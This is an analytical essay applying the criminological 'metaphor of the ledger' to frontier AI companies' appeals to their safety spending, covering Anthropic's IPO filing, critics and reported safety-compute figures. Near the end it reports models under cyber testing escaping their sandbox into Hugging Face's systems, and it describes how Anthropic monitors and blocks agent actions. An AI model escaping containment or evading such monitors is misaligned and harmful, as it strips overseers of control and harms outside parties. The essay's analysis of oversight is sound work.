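# The Metaphor of the Ledger and AI Companies' Safety Spending

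## What the metaphor of the ledger claims

The metaphor of the ledger is a way of excusing bad conduct by pointing to good conduct. Someone who uses it treats a life or a career as an account book, with good deeds as credits and harms as debits, and considers the harms excused if the credits outweigh them. The criminologist Carl Klockars coined the term in *The Professional Fence* (1974) after conversations with a man who made his living from stolen goods. Criminologists class it as a neutralization, a justification people use to break a rule they accept and still avoid guilt, in their own eyes or in other people's.

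Researchers have since found the same reasoning among office workers and antiquities dealers. It also fits the frontier companies, which build the most capable AI systems. Several of them call their technology dangerous, keep making it more powerful, and point to what they spend on making it safer.

### Breaking a rule one believes in

Sykes and Matza (1957), in *Techniques of Neutralization*, argued that juvenile delinquents mostly accept society's ordinary rules but make exceptions for themselves. A leading theory in the 1950s held instead that delinquents lived by an inverted moral code, in which theft and violence counted as right. Sykes and Matza pointed out that many delinquents felt shame, admired honest people, and considered some people, such as friends, off limits for robbery. They argued that delinquents extend the exceptions that criminal law already allows, such as self-defence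 and insanity, using five techniques: denying responsibility, denying the injury, denying the victim, condemning the condemners, and appealing to higher loyalties. Most earlier writers had treated rationalizations as stories that offenders tell afterwards, but Sykes and Matza argued that an excuse can come before the act and remove the guilt that would otherwise have prevented it.

### Vincent's good side

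Klockars later added the metaphor of the ledger to the original five techniques of neutralization. He studied one professional fence, Vincent Swaggi, who bought goods from thieves and resold them. Vincent saw little difference between himself and his customers, many of whom owned businesses, and described making a hustler out of a Seventh-day Adventist priest.

*Stolen Goods* (Henry, 1975), a thesis on people who trade in stolen goods as a sideline, reproduces the speech that gave the metaphor its name. In it, Vincent admits to wrongdoing: "Sure I've done some bad things in my life. Who hasn't?" He then asks his listener to count the good things too, and concludes, "no doubt about it, I've gotta come out on the good side."

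The debit column holds Vincent's wrongdoing, above all the trade in stolen goods. The credit column can hold any good thing he ever did for anyone, even if it had no connection to the people his trade had hurt. In the speech, he starts from the total, without listing any entries or giving them weights.

He also defended himself by reasoning that somebody else would buy if he refused, so his refusal would change nothing. If that is true, his debit is zero and he needs no credits. People use both defences together, even though the second implies that there is no harm to make up for.

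Henry read the ledger speech as a defence of character, in which Vincent sets his offences within his whole past so that people won't judge him only as a criminal. Henry mentions a fellow researcher's complaint that the idea added little to the sociologist Erving Goffman's older notion of "biography". He drew mainly on sixteen people who bought and sold stolen goods among workmates and neighbours, and he seldom heard them defend themselves in this way. They more often told him that everybody did it, including the police.

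### The argument in three premises

Vincent's reasoning rests on three premises:

1. Good and bad acts share a scale, so that some amount of the one equals some amount of the other.
2. The acts all belong to one account, that of the person who did them, whoever gained and whoever lost.
3. If the account shows a positive balance, the bad acts in it are acceptable.

The conclusion follows from these premises and the factual claim that Vincent's own balance is positive. Anyone who disagrees with it has to reject a premise or dispute the total.

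Vincent's sum is easy to challenge because he does his own bookkeeping. The premises are harder to judge. Putting harms and benefits on a common scale looks harmless when the harm is a stolen television, which money can replace. It is much less clear how many favours to the neighbours would offset frightening one householder, or whether the question makes sense at all. The second premise, about whose ledger it is, looks like a mere convention, but it lets Vincent offset what he took from one person with what he gives to another.

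The third premise slides from judging the person to judging the act. Vincent concludes that he himself comes out on the good side. Even if he does, it doesn't follow that buying stolen goods was all right. A burglar may be a devoted father, and a better man than his criminal record suggests, but that doesn't make the burglary any better. The premise also slides from judging past acts to permitting future ones. Vincent is looking back over his life. Someone who consults the ledger before acting, and treats a surplus as permission, is making a bolder use of it, one that fits Sykes and Matza's idea that the excuse can precede the offence.

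### How much the ledger concedes

By the 2010s the list of known excuses was long and disorganized. In *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, Kaptein and van Helvoort (2019) gathered 1,251 different examples from the literature on crime, psychology, ethics and management, and sorted them into four categories, twelve techniques and sixty subtechniques. They ordered the categories by how much the speaker admits. In the first, people distort the facts and admit nothing. In the second, they admit the facts but negate the norm, denying that the rule settles the matter. In the third and fourth, they admit the wrong but deny responsibility for it, blaming either their circumstances or some weakness in themselves.

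Kaptein and van Helvoort put the ledger in their second category, negating the norm, under a technique they call relativizing the norm violation. The speaker admits to breaking the rule but argues that it isn't that bad. The ledger is the fourth of the five arguments they list: other people do worse, it happens rarely, it could have been more serious, good deeds balance it, and the speaker is sorry.

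The position matters because, in Kaptein and van Helvoort's scheme, anyone who uses an excuse can no longer consistently use the ones above it. A person who uses the metaphor of the ledger can no longer say that nothing happened, that the rule doesn't apply, or that the offence was trivial. Kaptein and van Helvoort accept that real people don't argue this consistently, and Vincent didn't. But anyone who wants to be consistent admits, by offering good deeds as credits, that they have also done something wrong.

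To test the scheme, Kaptein and van Helvoort asked nine academics and practitioners to sort thirty randomly chosen examples. The sorters agreed with them on the subtechnique in 85% of cases and on the broader technique in 93%. Those figures are respectable, but the ledger category itself is broad. It includes people who set a wrong against their own good deeds or against wrongs that others have done to them. Kaptein and van Helvoort even treat moral licensing, the proposed tendency to behave worse after doing good, as another name for the same thing.

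### Testing the ledger at the office

Some of the quantitative evidence concerns the minor offence of reading the sports pages and private e-mail during work hours. Lim, Teo and Loo reported in *The IT Way of Idling on the Job* (2001) that workers felt justified in doing this when their employer had treated them unfairly or when they had put in extra effort. Lim then tested the metaphor of the ledger directly in *The IT way of loafing on the job* (2002).

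Lim posted a questionnaire online in Singapore, advertised it in newsgroups and on an internet provider's page, and offered a phonecard to the first hundred participants. The 188 working adults who answered were 30 years old on average and used the internet at work for about 2.4 hours a day. To measure the ledger, Lim asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that private internet use was all right if, for example, they had to do excessive amounts of work or put in extra time to finish a job. Eleven more questions covered how often they browsed or e-mailed for private purposes, which Lim called cyberloafing. Lim also asked how fair they found their rewards, the company's procedures and their supervisor's treatment of them.

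The average answer to the ledger questions was 3.26, slightly toward agreement. Respondents who agreed more strongly also cyberloafed more, with a correlation of 0.39 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Lim then fitted a statistical model in which unfair treatment encourages ledger thinking, which in turn encourages cyberloafing. In the model, an increase of one standard deviation in ledger thinking went with an increase of 0.70 standard deviations in cyberloafing. All three kinds of fairness went with less ledger thinking, with coefficients of −0.48 for rewards, −0.46 for procedures and −0.42 for treatment by the supervisor.

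The plain correlation, which is the more conservative figure, means that ledger thinking and loafing share about 15% of their variation. Because the survey was taken at a single moment, it can't show which came first, and workers who already waste time online may pick up the excuse later. Lim also tested a rival model in which unfair treatment leads straight to loafing and the ledger plays no part. That model fitted the data too, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the two. Lim's preference for the ledger model is reasonable, but the data don't require it. The survey is much stronger evidence that the excuse and the conduct are linked than that the excuse produces the conduct.

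Rajah and Lim later asked whether cyberloafers justify their loafing to themselves or make up for it with helpful work beyond their formal duties. Cyberloafers tended to do both, though Rajah and Lim had expected them to do one or the other. So the credits in a ledger can be real, even when the person entering them has an obvious motive to find some.

### Who gets the credit and who bears the loss

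If an employee works an unpaid evening and spends half an hour of the next morning on holiday websites, the same employer gains the evening and loses the half hour, and may well come out ahead. Lim describes such workers as cashing in credits that the company has failed to reward, which is closer to collecting a debt than to atoning for a wrong. The employer may still dispute the amount, or point out that nobody agreed to payment in this form. Some of the people Henry interviewed talked about pilfering from work in a similar way. They said their wages were so low that they were only taking back what was theirs.

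Vincent can't say this. The people whose goods the thieves took got nothing from his kindness to somebody else. He has a many-party ledger, so his argument depends almost entirely on the second premise. The entries belong together only because Vincent appears in all of them.

Mackenzie (2006), in *Psychosocial Balance Sheets*, found a many-party ledger in a more respectable trade, the antiquities market. He drew on forty interviews, most of them with people in that market, in eight cities from New York to Chiang Mai. Some dealers felt entitled to buy even objects they knew to be illicit. They said they were saving chance finds from destruction, keeping them in better conditions than the country of origin could offer, and educating the world about foreign cultures. Mackenzie took up Klockars's metaphor and described their reasoning as a set of imaginary balance sheets. The benefits go to collectors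 and museums, largely in rich countries, while the losses fall on archaeology and on the countries whose temples and graves the looters break open. A looted statue can be returned, but once looters have disturbed the ground around it, whatever archaeologists could have learned there is permanently lost.

Lim's figures therefore describe only people who feel that the party they are taking from already owes them something. They don't establish whether good deeds to strangers ease the conscience as much as being owed something does, or whether such deeds should.

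### Why the question arises for AI companies

Kaptein and van Helvoort cite research on tobacco managers who dismissed the evidence that smoking does harm. Because those managers disputed the harm, they did not need a ledger to set good deeds against it. The heads of several frontier companies have said in public that systems like theirs could do enormous damage, so they can hardly avoid citing good deeds of their own. They point to safety teams, published research and charitable pledges, and in October 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, offered a list of costly decisions.

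An AI company's ledger falls somewhere between the employee's and the fence's. A sufficiently dangerous AI system would threaten nearly everyone, and safety research that worked would protect nearly everyone, so the people at risk and the people who benefit overlap far more than they did in Vincent's case. But the public never agreed to the exchange, and investors and customers receive much of the gain. Some safety work also makes the company's own product less dangerous, which reduces the debits rather than offsetting them as Vincent's favours did. For a fence, the equivalent would be turning away stolen goods rather than giving to charity.

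Calling the companies' argument a neutralization does not refute it. When Sykes and Matza described the denial of responsibility, they said they were concerned with how it deflects blame, not with whether it is valid. A delinquent who blames unloving parents may really have had them. Mackenzie, who criticized the antiquities dealers, allowed that some of their justifications may be valid, though he thought many had little basis in fact. A company could likewise repeat the ledger argument because it is comforting and still be right. Whether it is right depends on the three premises and the sum, not on why people like the argument.

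## Identifying what a company's appeal to its safety work asserts

When critics call a frontier company reckless and the company answers by pointing to its safety work, it could be making any of four claims:

- An offset claim: separate goods make up for the risk the company creates.
- A mitigation claim: the safety work reduces that same risk.
- A comparison claim: the world is safer with the company than it would be without it.
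- A character claim: the company has made costly choices, and these prove that its motives are good.

Only the offset claim is strictly a ledger claim, because only it depends on all three of Vincent's premises. A company that claims mitigation argues that its debit is smaller than critics think. A company that makes a comparison claim argues that its absence would make things worse, which goes further than Vincent's other defence, that somebody else would buy if he refused. A speaker who makes a character claim defends the person without defending the act, which is what Henry thought Vincent was doing.

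### Offset claims

An offset claim is true if and only if the good is real, would not have happened anyway, and outweighs the risk on some common scale, and a surplus of that sort makes it acceptable to impose the risk. A critic can therefore accept that the company did good and still refute the claim by showing that the people who gain are not the people in danger, or that no amount of this good could make up for that kind of harm.

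Frontier companies more often set the benefits of AI against its risks than they do their safety research. In the February 2025 version of its AI principles, Google, the parent of Google DeepMind, committed to developing and deploying AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that the spread of AI was "one of the largest opportunities in history" to improve people's lives and work, according to CBS News in *Anthropic files for IPO* (2026). A new medicine does not make a dangerous model safer, so anyone who cites the medicine to offset the danger is keeping a ledger. The same is true of citing a charitable pledge, such as the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to the extent that the money goes to causes unrelated to AI risk.

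Safety research can also be an offset if it doesn't address the risk being discussed. Suppose a company finds a way to stop chatbots from giving bad medical advice. The research mitigates that risk, but it is an offset when the company cites it in response to a question about losing control of a far more capable system.

### Mitigation claims

A mitigation claim is true if the company's systems carry less risk than the same systems would without the safety work. It is false if the safeguards don't work or the company has dropped them. It can also go wrong if the safeguards give the company the confidence to release something more dangerous than it otherwise would have.

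Most of the companies' formal safety policies are mitigation claims. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind committed to testing its models for early signs of capabilities that could cause severe harm, and to applying protections when a model came close to having those capabilities. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for risk reports and outside review of them.

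Amodei set out the general argument behind such policies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026). He argues that the risks of AI depend on what developers do, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. In his view, whether someone can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer installs and how the developer tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore thinks that asking whether AI's benefits are worth its risks is the wrong place to start, because the question treats the size of the risks as given.

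Amodei is right that the risk isn't given, and this is a fair objection to weighing a single probability of disaster against a list of benefits. But he concedes that nobody can reduce the risks to zero, so some risk will remain even after a company has made every right choice. Someone still has to answer the question he dislikes, which is why everybody else should accept that risk. His answer is that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he gives no number. If the risk depends on the builders' choices, it also depends on how fast they build and whether they build at all. Amodei accepts the point about speed, and in much of the essay he argues for slowing down.

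### Comparison claims

A comparison claim depends on the company's own models and on how the company affects its rivals, governments and the speed of the whole field. It also depends on what would have happened without the company, which nobody can observe.

The mitigation claim can be true whether or not the comparison claim is, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a company's models would carry 10 units of risk without safeguards and carry 4 with them, so the mitigation claim is true. Suppose also that competition from the company hurries its rivals into creating 3 more units of risk, while its example persuades them to take precautions that remove 5. The world then has 4 + 3 − 5 = 2 more units of risk than it would have had without the company, so the comparison claim is false. If the rivals' precautions removed 8 units and the company's own safeguards worked just as well as before,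 the total would be −1 and the comparison claim would be true.

OpenAI made an early version of the argument in its April 2018 Charter, where it said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how the technology affects society, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in July 2024 that openly released models would be safer than closed ones because many more people could examine them. He was comparing two ways of releasing AI, so even if he was right, it wouldn't follow that the total risk is lower with Meta at the frontier than without it.

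Anthropic makes this appeal most directly. Amodei argues that a company that builds AI carefully can make the overall risk lower than if the company didn't exist, mainly through a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its good practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Even critics agree with him in part. The pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, calls the strategy deeply flawed but accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. That improvement is one term in the sum, like the 5 or the 8 in the example above.

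In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) describes joining Anthropic in October 2024, leading a research infrastructure team, and leaving partly because of lost confidence that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh believes that Anthropic sped up the race by pushing the frontier and by adding to the pressure on OpenAI and Google, and that its hawkish views of its competitors and of China have hampered cooperation. These are an insider's judgments, not measurements. The letter also identifies a bias anyone in Anthropic's position would face. Much of the company's case for pushing ahead is that it doesn't trust others to lead, so the better it thinks of its competitors, the harder its own acceleration is to justify. Like Vincent, who kept his own books, a company making a comparison claim relies on its own estimate of how badly others would have behaved.

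Frontier companies cannot all be more careful than the rivals that would replace them. They could all still make the world safer by improving one another's habits, but each would need evidence of that influence, not just a low opinion of its competitors.

### Character claims

A company's sacrifices prove good motives only if it really gave something up, expected to do so when it made the choice, and no selfish motive explains the choice equally well. The proof fails if the company gained back what it gave up, if the law or a customer forced the choice, or if the company reversed it once it required a larger sacrifice.

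Amodei makes a character claim when he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He listed costly decisions for the same purpose in October 2026, in reply to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Others sometimes make the claim on a company's behalf. In November 2026 OpenAI published its record of how well its base models predict text, which is some of the industry's most closely guarded information. Zarkesh called this "a true olive branch", because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. But Zarkesh also allowed that OpenAI might expect to gain from a slowdown agreement that used this measure. If OpenAI did expect that, the disclosure is weaker evidence of goodwill, though it may be just as useful to everyone else.

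Good motives don't make a model safe, since sincere people have built many dangerous things. A company's character still has some bearing on risk, because outsiders can't check everything it does and must guess how it will behave unobserved. If a company has a record of restraint that cost it money, that is a reason to expect more restraint, but it is a poor substitute for checking what can be checked.

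### How Anthropic presented safety to investors

A prospectus is a useful place to see which claims a company is willing to make, because people who believe them may lose money. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October, presents safety on its cover page mainly as a matter of corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a form it calls consistent with its commitment to AI safety and responsibility. Delaware law requires such a company to balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and a stated public purpose, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect directors who will make up a majority of the board.

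This is a character claim in legal form. In one respect it is better than a list of sacrifices, because a rule can keep working after the founders' motives change. How much the claim proves depends on what the rule would prevent. A duty to balance three interests does not put safety above returns. The founders also receive a share carrying 50.1% of the vote on stockholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

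In the filing, Anthropic also warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Mowshowitz objected that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly, and that it played down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that it gave little space to the risks for everybody else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. A share prospectus exists to warn investors, so the limited coverage of risks to the public is not surprising. But it means the filing can't support an offset claim, which needs an account of the harm to others as well as the good.

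In its IPO filing, Anthropic warned that its public positions on safety and regulation could bring political backlash. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*, it listed investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and trouble over staff visas as possible results. Anthropic said it expected to continue its political advocacy anyway. A company that keeps its position despite such risks probably believes it, although most of these harms were still only possibilities when Anthropic filed.

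Mowshowitz interprets the core of Anthropic's business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that build better AI systems. He thinks Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. This part of the filing drew the most organized attack.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories write that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build recursively self-improving AI, although the company warns that people could lose control of such systems and that power could end up in few hands. They accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while it quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suited it. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness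 as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the share sale raised more than $81 billion and that the statement had over 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the Nobel economist Oliver Hart and several moral philosophers. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who has long warned about AI, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build it as fast as possible. Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026) quotes a statement by Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, who said that the signatories differ on nearly every question but all see a danger in a company that comes to equate its own dominance with the greater good. The range of signatories is strong evidence that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but much weaker evidence about risk, because people who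 disagree about how dangerous AI is can hardly agree on how much danger one company adds.

The charge about branding weakens the character claim. If a reputation for safety attracts capital and staff, then safety work benefits the company, which can't present all of it as sacrifice. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. This supports his comparison claim, because it gives rivals a reason to copy the practice, but it also weakens his character claim, because it shows that Anthropic benefited. The Center also pointed out, as Constantin reported, that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A company loses the credit for making a promise if it withdraws the promise before having to keep it.

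The signatories' objections barely weaken the comparison claim. Someone who sincerely believed that a worse company would otherwise build self-improving AI first could warn about it and race to build it without contradiction. The signatories think this reasoning is reckless, but they don't argue that the world would be safer without Anthropic, and their preamble describes its rivals as racing too. "Not a safe AI company" is an absolute judgment, and it can be true of a company that is safer than all the others. Mowshowitz made this point in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

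The signatories name concentration of power as a risk that most safeguards do not address, though they do not argue that Anthropic's safeguards fail. Training a model to obey its developer perfectly would reduce the danger of losing control of it, but would do nothing to prevent a concentration of power and might even help the developer amass it. Work on controlling models can at best offset that risk by reducing a different one.

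### Soares on the duty to change the circumstances

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, signed the statement and published a separate criticism the next day. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (Soares, 2026), he describes the excuse he hears from AI companies' leaders, that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than the competition. He says he isn't sure whether that makes it moral to build a technology that threatens everyone's life. He is confident, though, that anyone who takes on the responsibility of building superintelligence also takes on "an even greater responsibility" to do everything in their power to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

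Soares's argument addresses the comparison claim, and it would apply even if that claim were true. The company compares the world as it is with a world in which the company doesn't exist. Soares wants a further comparison, with a world in which the company exists and uses all its influence to end the race. A company could leave the world better off than if it didn't exist and still do much less good than it was able to. His argument doesn't settle whether the safeguards work or whether Anthropic has lowered the risk. It bears on the character claim only indirectly, because the relevant sacrifices would be those the company made to change the race, not those it made to take part a little more carefully.

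Amodei can reply that he is trying to change the circumstances. In the November essay he proposes legislation with mandatory testing, evaluators embedded in the companies and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and he describes voluntary first steps towards such a law. In October, after reading the prospectus, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. By late November Zarkesh was crediting the company with delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capability work to safety. Those changes are real movement in the direction Soares wants, but they fall well short of "everything in your power". Few people or companies have ever met that standard in anything, and Soares's argument would be more useful with a lower standard that a company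 could visibly pass or fail.

### How one claim turns into another

In one sentence, Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping AI development, each a different kind of claim. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a comparison; that AI has great benefits, which is an offset; and that he believes AI can be built safely, which is a prediction about mitigation. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, so by his own account the first two reasons would not be enough to justify continuing without the third.

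There is nothing wrong with having three reasons. The trouble starts when evidence for one of them passes for evidence of another. Earlier in the essay Amodei writes that Anthropic's track record validates its overall strategy, and his next sentence is about the revenue and commercial lead it gave up. The strategy was to lower the total risk from AI. The sacrifices show that the company was willing to pay for it, and whether the risk went down is a separate matter. Speakers can mark such a slide by saying what the next claim needs that the last one didn't supply:

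| The slide | Wording that marks it |
|---|---|
| From mitigation to comparison | "Our safeguards make our own models less dangerous. Whether the world is safer with us also depends on how much we speed up our rivals, and our evidence on that is as follows." |
| From character to comparison | "These decisions cost us money. They show that we meant well, but not that we lowered the risk." |
| From mitigation to offset | "Some risk remains after our safeguards. We think AI's benefits justify it, and we have not asked the people who bear it." |
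| From comparison to permission | "We think we are better than the alternative. We have not yet shown that we are safe enough." |

Critics also shift from one claim to another without saying so. *The MisAnthropic Statement* cites weakened pledges and self-serving lobbying, which are evidence about Anthropic's character, and concludes that Anthropic is not safe, which is partly a claim about its models. It could have said that its signatories no longer trust Anthropic because the company weakened its promises, and treated the danger of Anthropic's systems as a separate question.

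## Measuring how much safety work companies do

Frontier AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much safety work they do. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its computing for AI research and development in one week of July. A month earlier, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. These figures can't show which company does more safety work, because the first is a share of all research and development computing and the second is an increase in the computing cost of only the monitored work.

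### Money, staff, computing and publications

Money is the natural unit for a ledger because it puts salaries and chips on one scale. But someone has to divide the costs that serve several purposes. If a company trains a model and then both sells it and runs safety experiments on it, its accountants could charge the training to either activity. Safety budgets also leave out the cost of restraint, such as the revenue a company loses when it holds back a model for a month.

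A staff count shows how many people work on safety, but not how much computing power they can use or whether anyone has to listen to them. It also becomes less informative as AI takes over research, because teams of the same size can do very different amounts of work depending on how many AI agents they have. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic estimated its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task roughly means doing most of it from high-level instructions while a human supervises.

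Computing is easier for outsiders to check because chips can be counted. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's description of computing as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Outsiders can verify the total, but it is much harder to verify what the computing is for, because a chip runs the same way whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable. Measuring computing also understates work that consists mostly of thinking and reading.

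Anyone can count a company's publications without its permission, but the count excludes unpublished work, which probably includes the company's most valuable work on capabilities.

Safety's share of a company's research can vary greatly depending on how it is measured. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, $8 billion of it on computing and $2 billion on staff. Safety gets 6% of the computing budget ($480 million) and 20% of the staff budget ($400 million), which together make up 8.8% of total spending. The company could accurately report any of these three percentages, and would probably choose the 20%.

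### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic published its estimate a few days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out three things to track: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. The computing figures cover 13 to 20 July.

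Anthropic's estimate of the share of its computing that goes to safety counted only safety research that didn't also advance capabilities, IT之家 reported. It also left out the computing that runs safety classifiers, which screen a model's use for signs of danger. Anthropic called the estimate conservative for these reasons. It added that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model, so the share of computing doesn't reflect the whole safety effort.

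These are fair points, so 6% is a minimum, provided that Anthropic's staff labelled the work correctly. The maximum is much harder to find. If work with both effects used another 4% of research computing, a broad definition of safety would give a total of 10%. If it used another 30%, the total would be 36%, but a company that only wanted a better product would have done much of that work anyway.

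Anthropic measured safety research as a share of its research computing, which excludes the computing used to serve customers. The same safety research would therefore make up less than 6% of the company's total computing.

A week is also a short period to measure, because AI companies train models in large bursts. If a company uses 100 units of research computing, 6 of them for safety, and then pauses a training run that was using 40 units, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% without any extra safety experiments. A series of weekly figures would show such swings, but a single week's figure can't show whether that week was typical.

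News reports disagree about what a second figure from the same week, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, safety took about 12% of the computing used for research that AI carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gives 12% as the share of research computing that went to AI-driven work of every kind. If IT之家 is right, safety gets twice its usual share where AI agents do the research, whereas the figure EconoTimes describes does not measure safety work at all. The IT之家 report is more detailed and appeared the day after Anthropic's publication, which is some reason to prefer it, but I would not base an argument on either reading.

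Anthropic compiled these figures itself. It called the measurements prototypes and acknowledged that comparing companies would require common methods and independent verification. It also planned to have evaluators from several outside organizations monitor such measures, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. That access would let evaluators compare the labels with the work they describe, which nobody can do from the percentage alone.

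Anthropic also reported what its monitoring does, which is a more direct measure of safety work than a share of computing. In August, one system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked roughly one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the filter misses actions it should block. Because humans read very few transcripts for activity on this scale, the review depends heavily on how well the automatic ranking picks out the worst cases.

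### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI's number came out of an emergency. In July, models it was testing for offensive hacking skills escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 7 August, an unreleased model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework.

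OpenAI announced its response on 18 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* covers tighter security for its research systems, more monitoring of its models' written reasoning, and more research on alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* that the new monitoring applies to the riskiest work and adds about 20% to the computing cost of that work. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra cost.

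The share of OpenAI's computing that goes to this monitoring depends on how much work the monitoring covers, so it can't be determined from the 20% figure alone. If monitoring covers a fraction *c* of the company's computing before monitoring is added, it adds 0.2*c*, and its share of the new total is 0.2*c* / (1 + 0.2*c*). Covering a tenth of the work would take about 2% of the total, covering half would take about 9%, and covering everything would take about 17%.

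Anthropic's 6% is safety research as a share of all research computing, and it excludes the company's safety classifiers. OpenAI's 20% is monitoring as a share of the computing being monitored, and it excludes safety research. Because the two figures measure different things, one company could truthfully report both.

OpenAI's figure is also an awkward measure of good deeds because it would grow with the amount of risky work being monitored. If the company doubled that work, the monitoring would double too, and OpenAI could then say that it had doubled its computing for this kind of safety work.

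The percentage leaves out delays to training, which may have been the more expensive part of the response. According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It used the time to strengthen and attack-test its research systems, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down, which may reflect a smaller danger rather than less caution. Comparing only the computing used for safety would miss this difference, one of the clearest between the two companies that month.

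### Counting publications

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure companies' safety effort from outside. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Finke gave the titles to Google's language model Gemini-Flash-3 and asked it how likely each item was to concern safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded each safety probability to yes or no and fitted a curve for each company to estimate how safety's share changed over time.

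Safety's share rose at OpenAI and seemed to rise slightly at Google DeepMind. It fell at Anthropic, a trend Finke called "very robust" and the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so reclassifying one of them can change a year's safety share by about 17 percentage points. Titles often don't show what a paper is about. Rounding also loses information. A paper that the model rated 45% likely to be about safety, 30% capabilities and 25% other would count as non-safety, even though safety was the most likely topic.

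Finke also raised several doubts. A paper in an index differs from a post on a company's front page, and OpenAI seemed more selective than Anthropic about what it posted. Anthropic's safety research might have held steady while its product teams published more. When reposting *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* on a discussion forum, Finke added that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, even at the lenient 90% level.

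A reader there pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke's program had not searched. Finke agreed that a second version should include it. The omission affects the most striking result, because the count would fall if Anthropic posted a growing share of its safety work on that blog, even if it did just as much of the work.

Another commenter objected that frontier companies rarely publish research that improves their best language models, while Google DeepMind freely publishes a lot of science that has little to do with them. The first habit raises safety's share of publications, and the second lowers it. Suppose a company completes 10 safety projects and 90 capability projects, and publishes 8 of each. Safety makes up 10% of its work but 50% of its publications. If the company also publishes 64 papers on biology and weather, safety's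 share of publications falls to 10%, which matches the original share of work only by coincidence.

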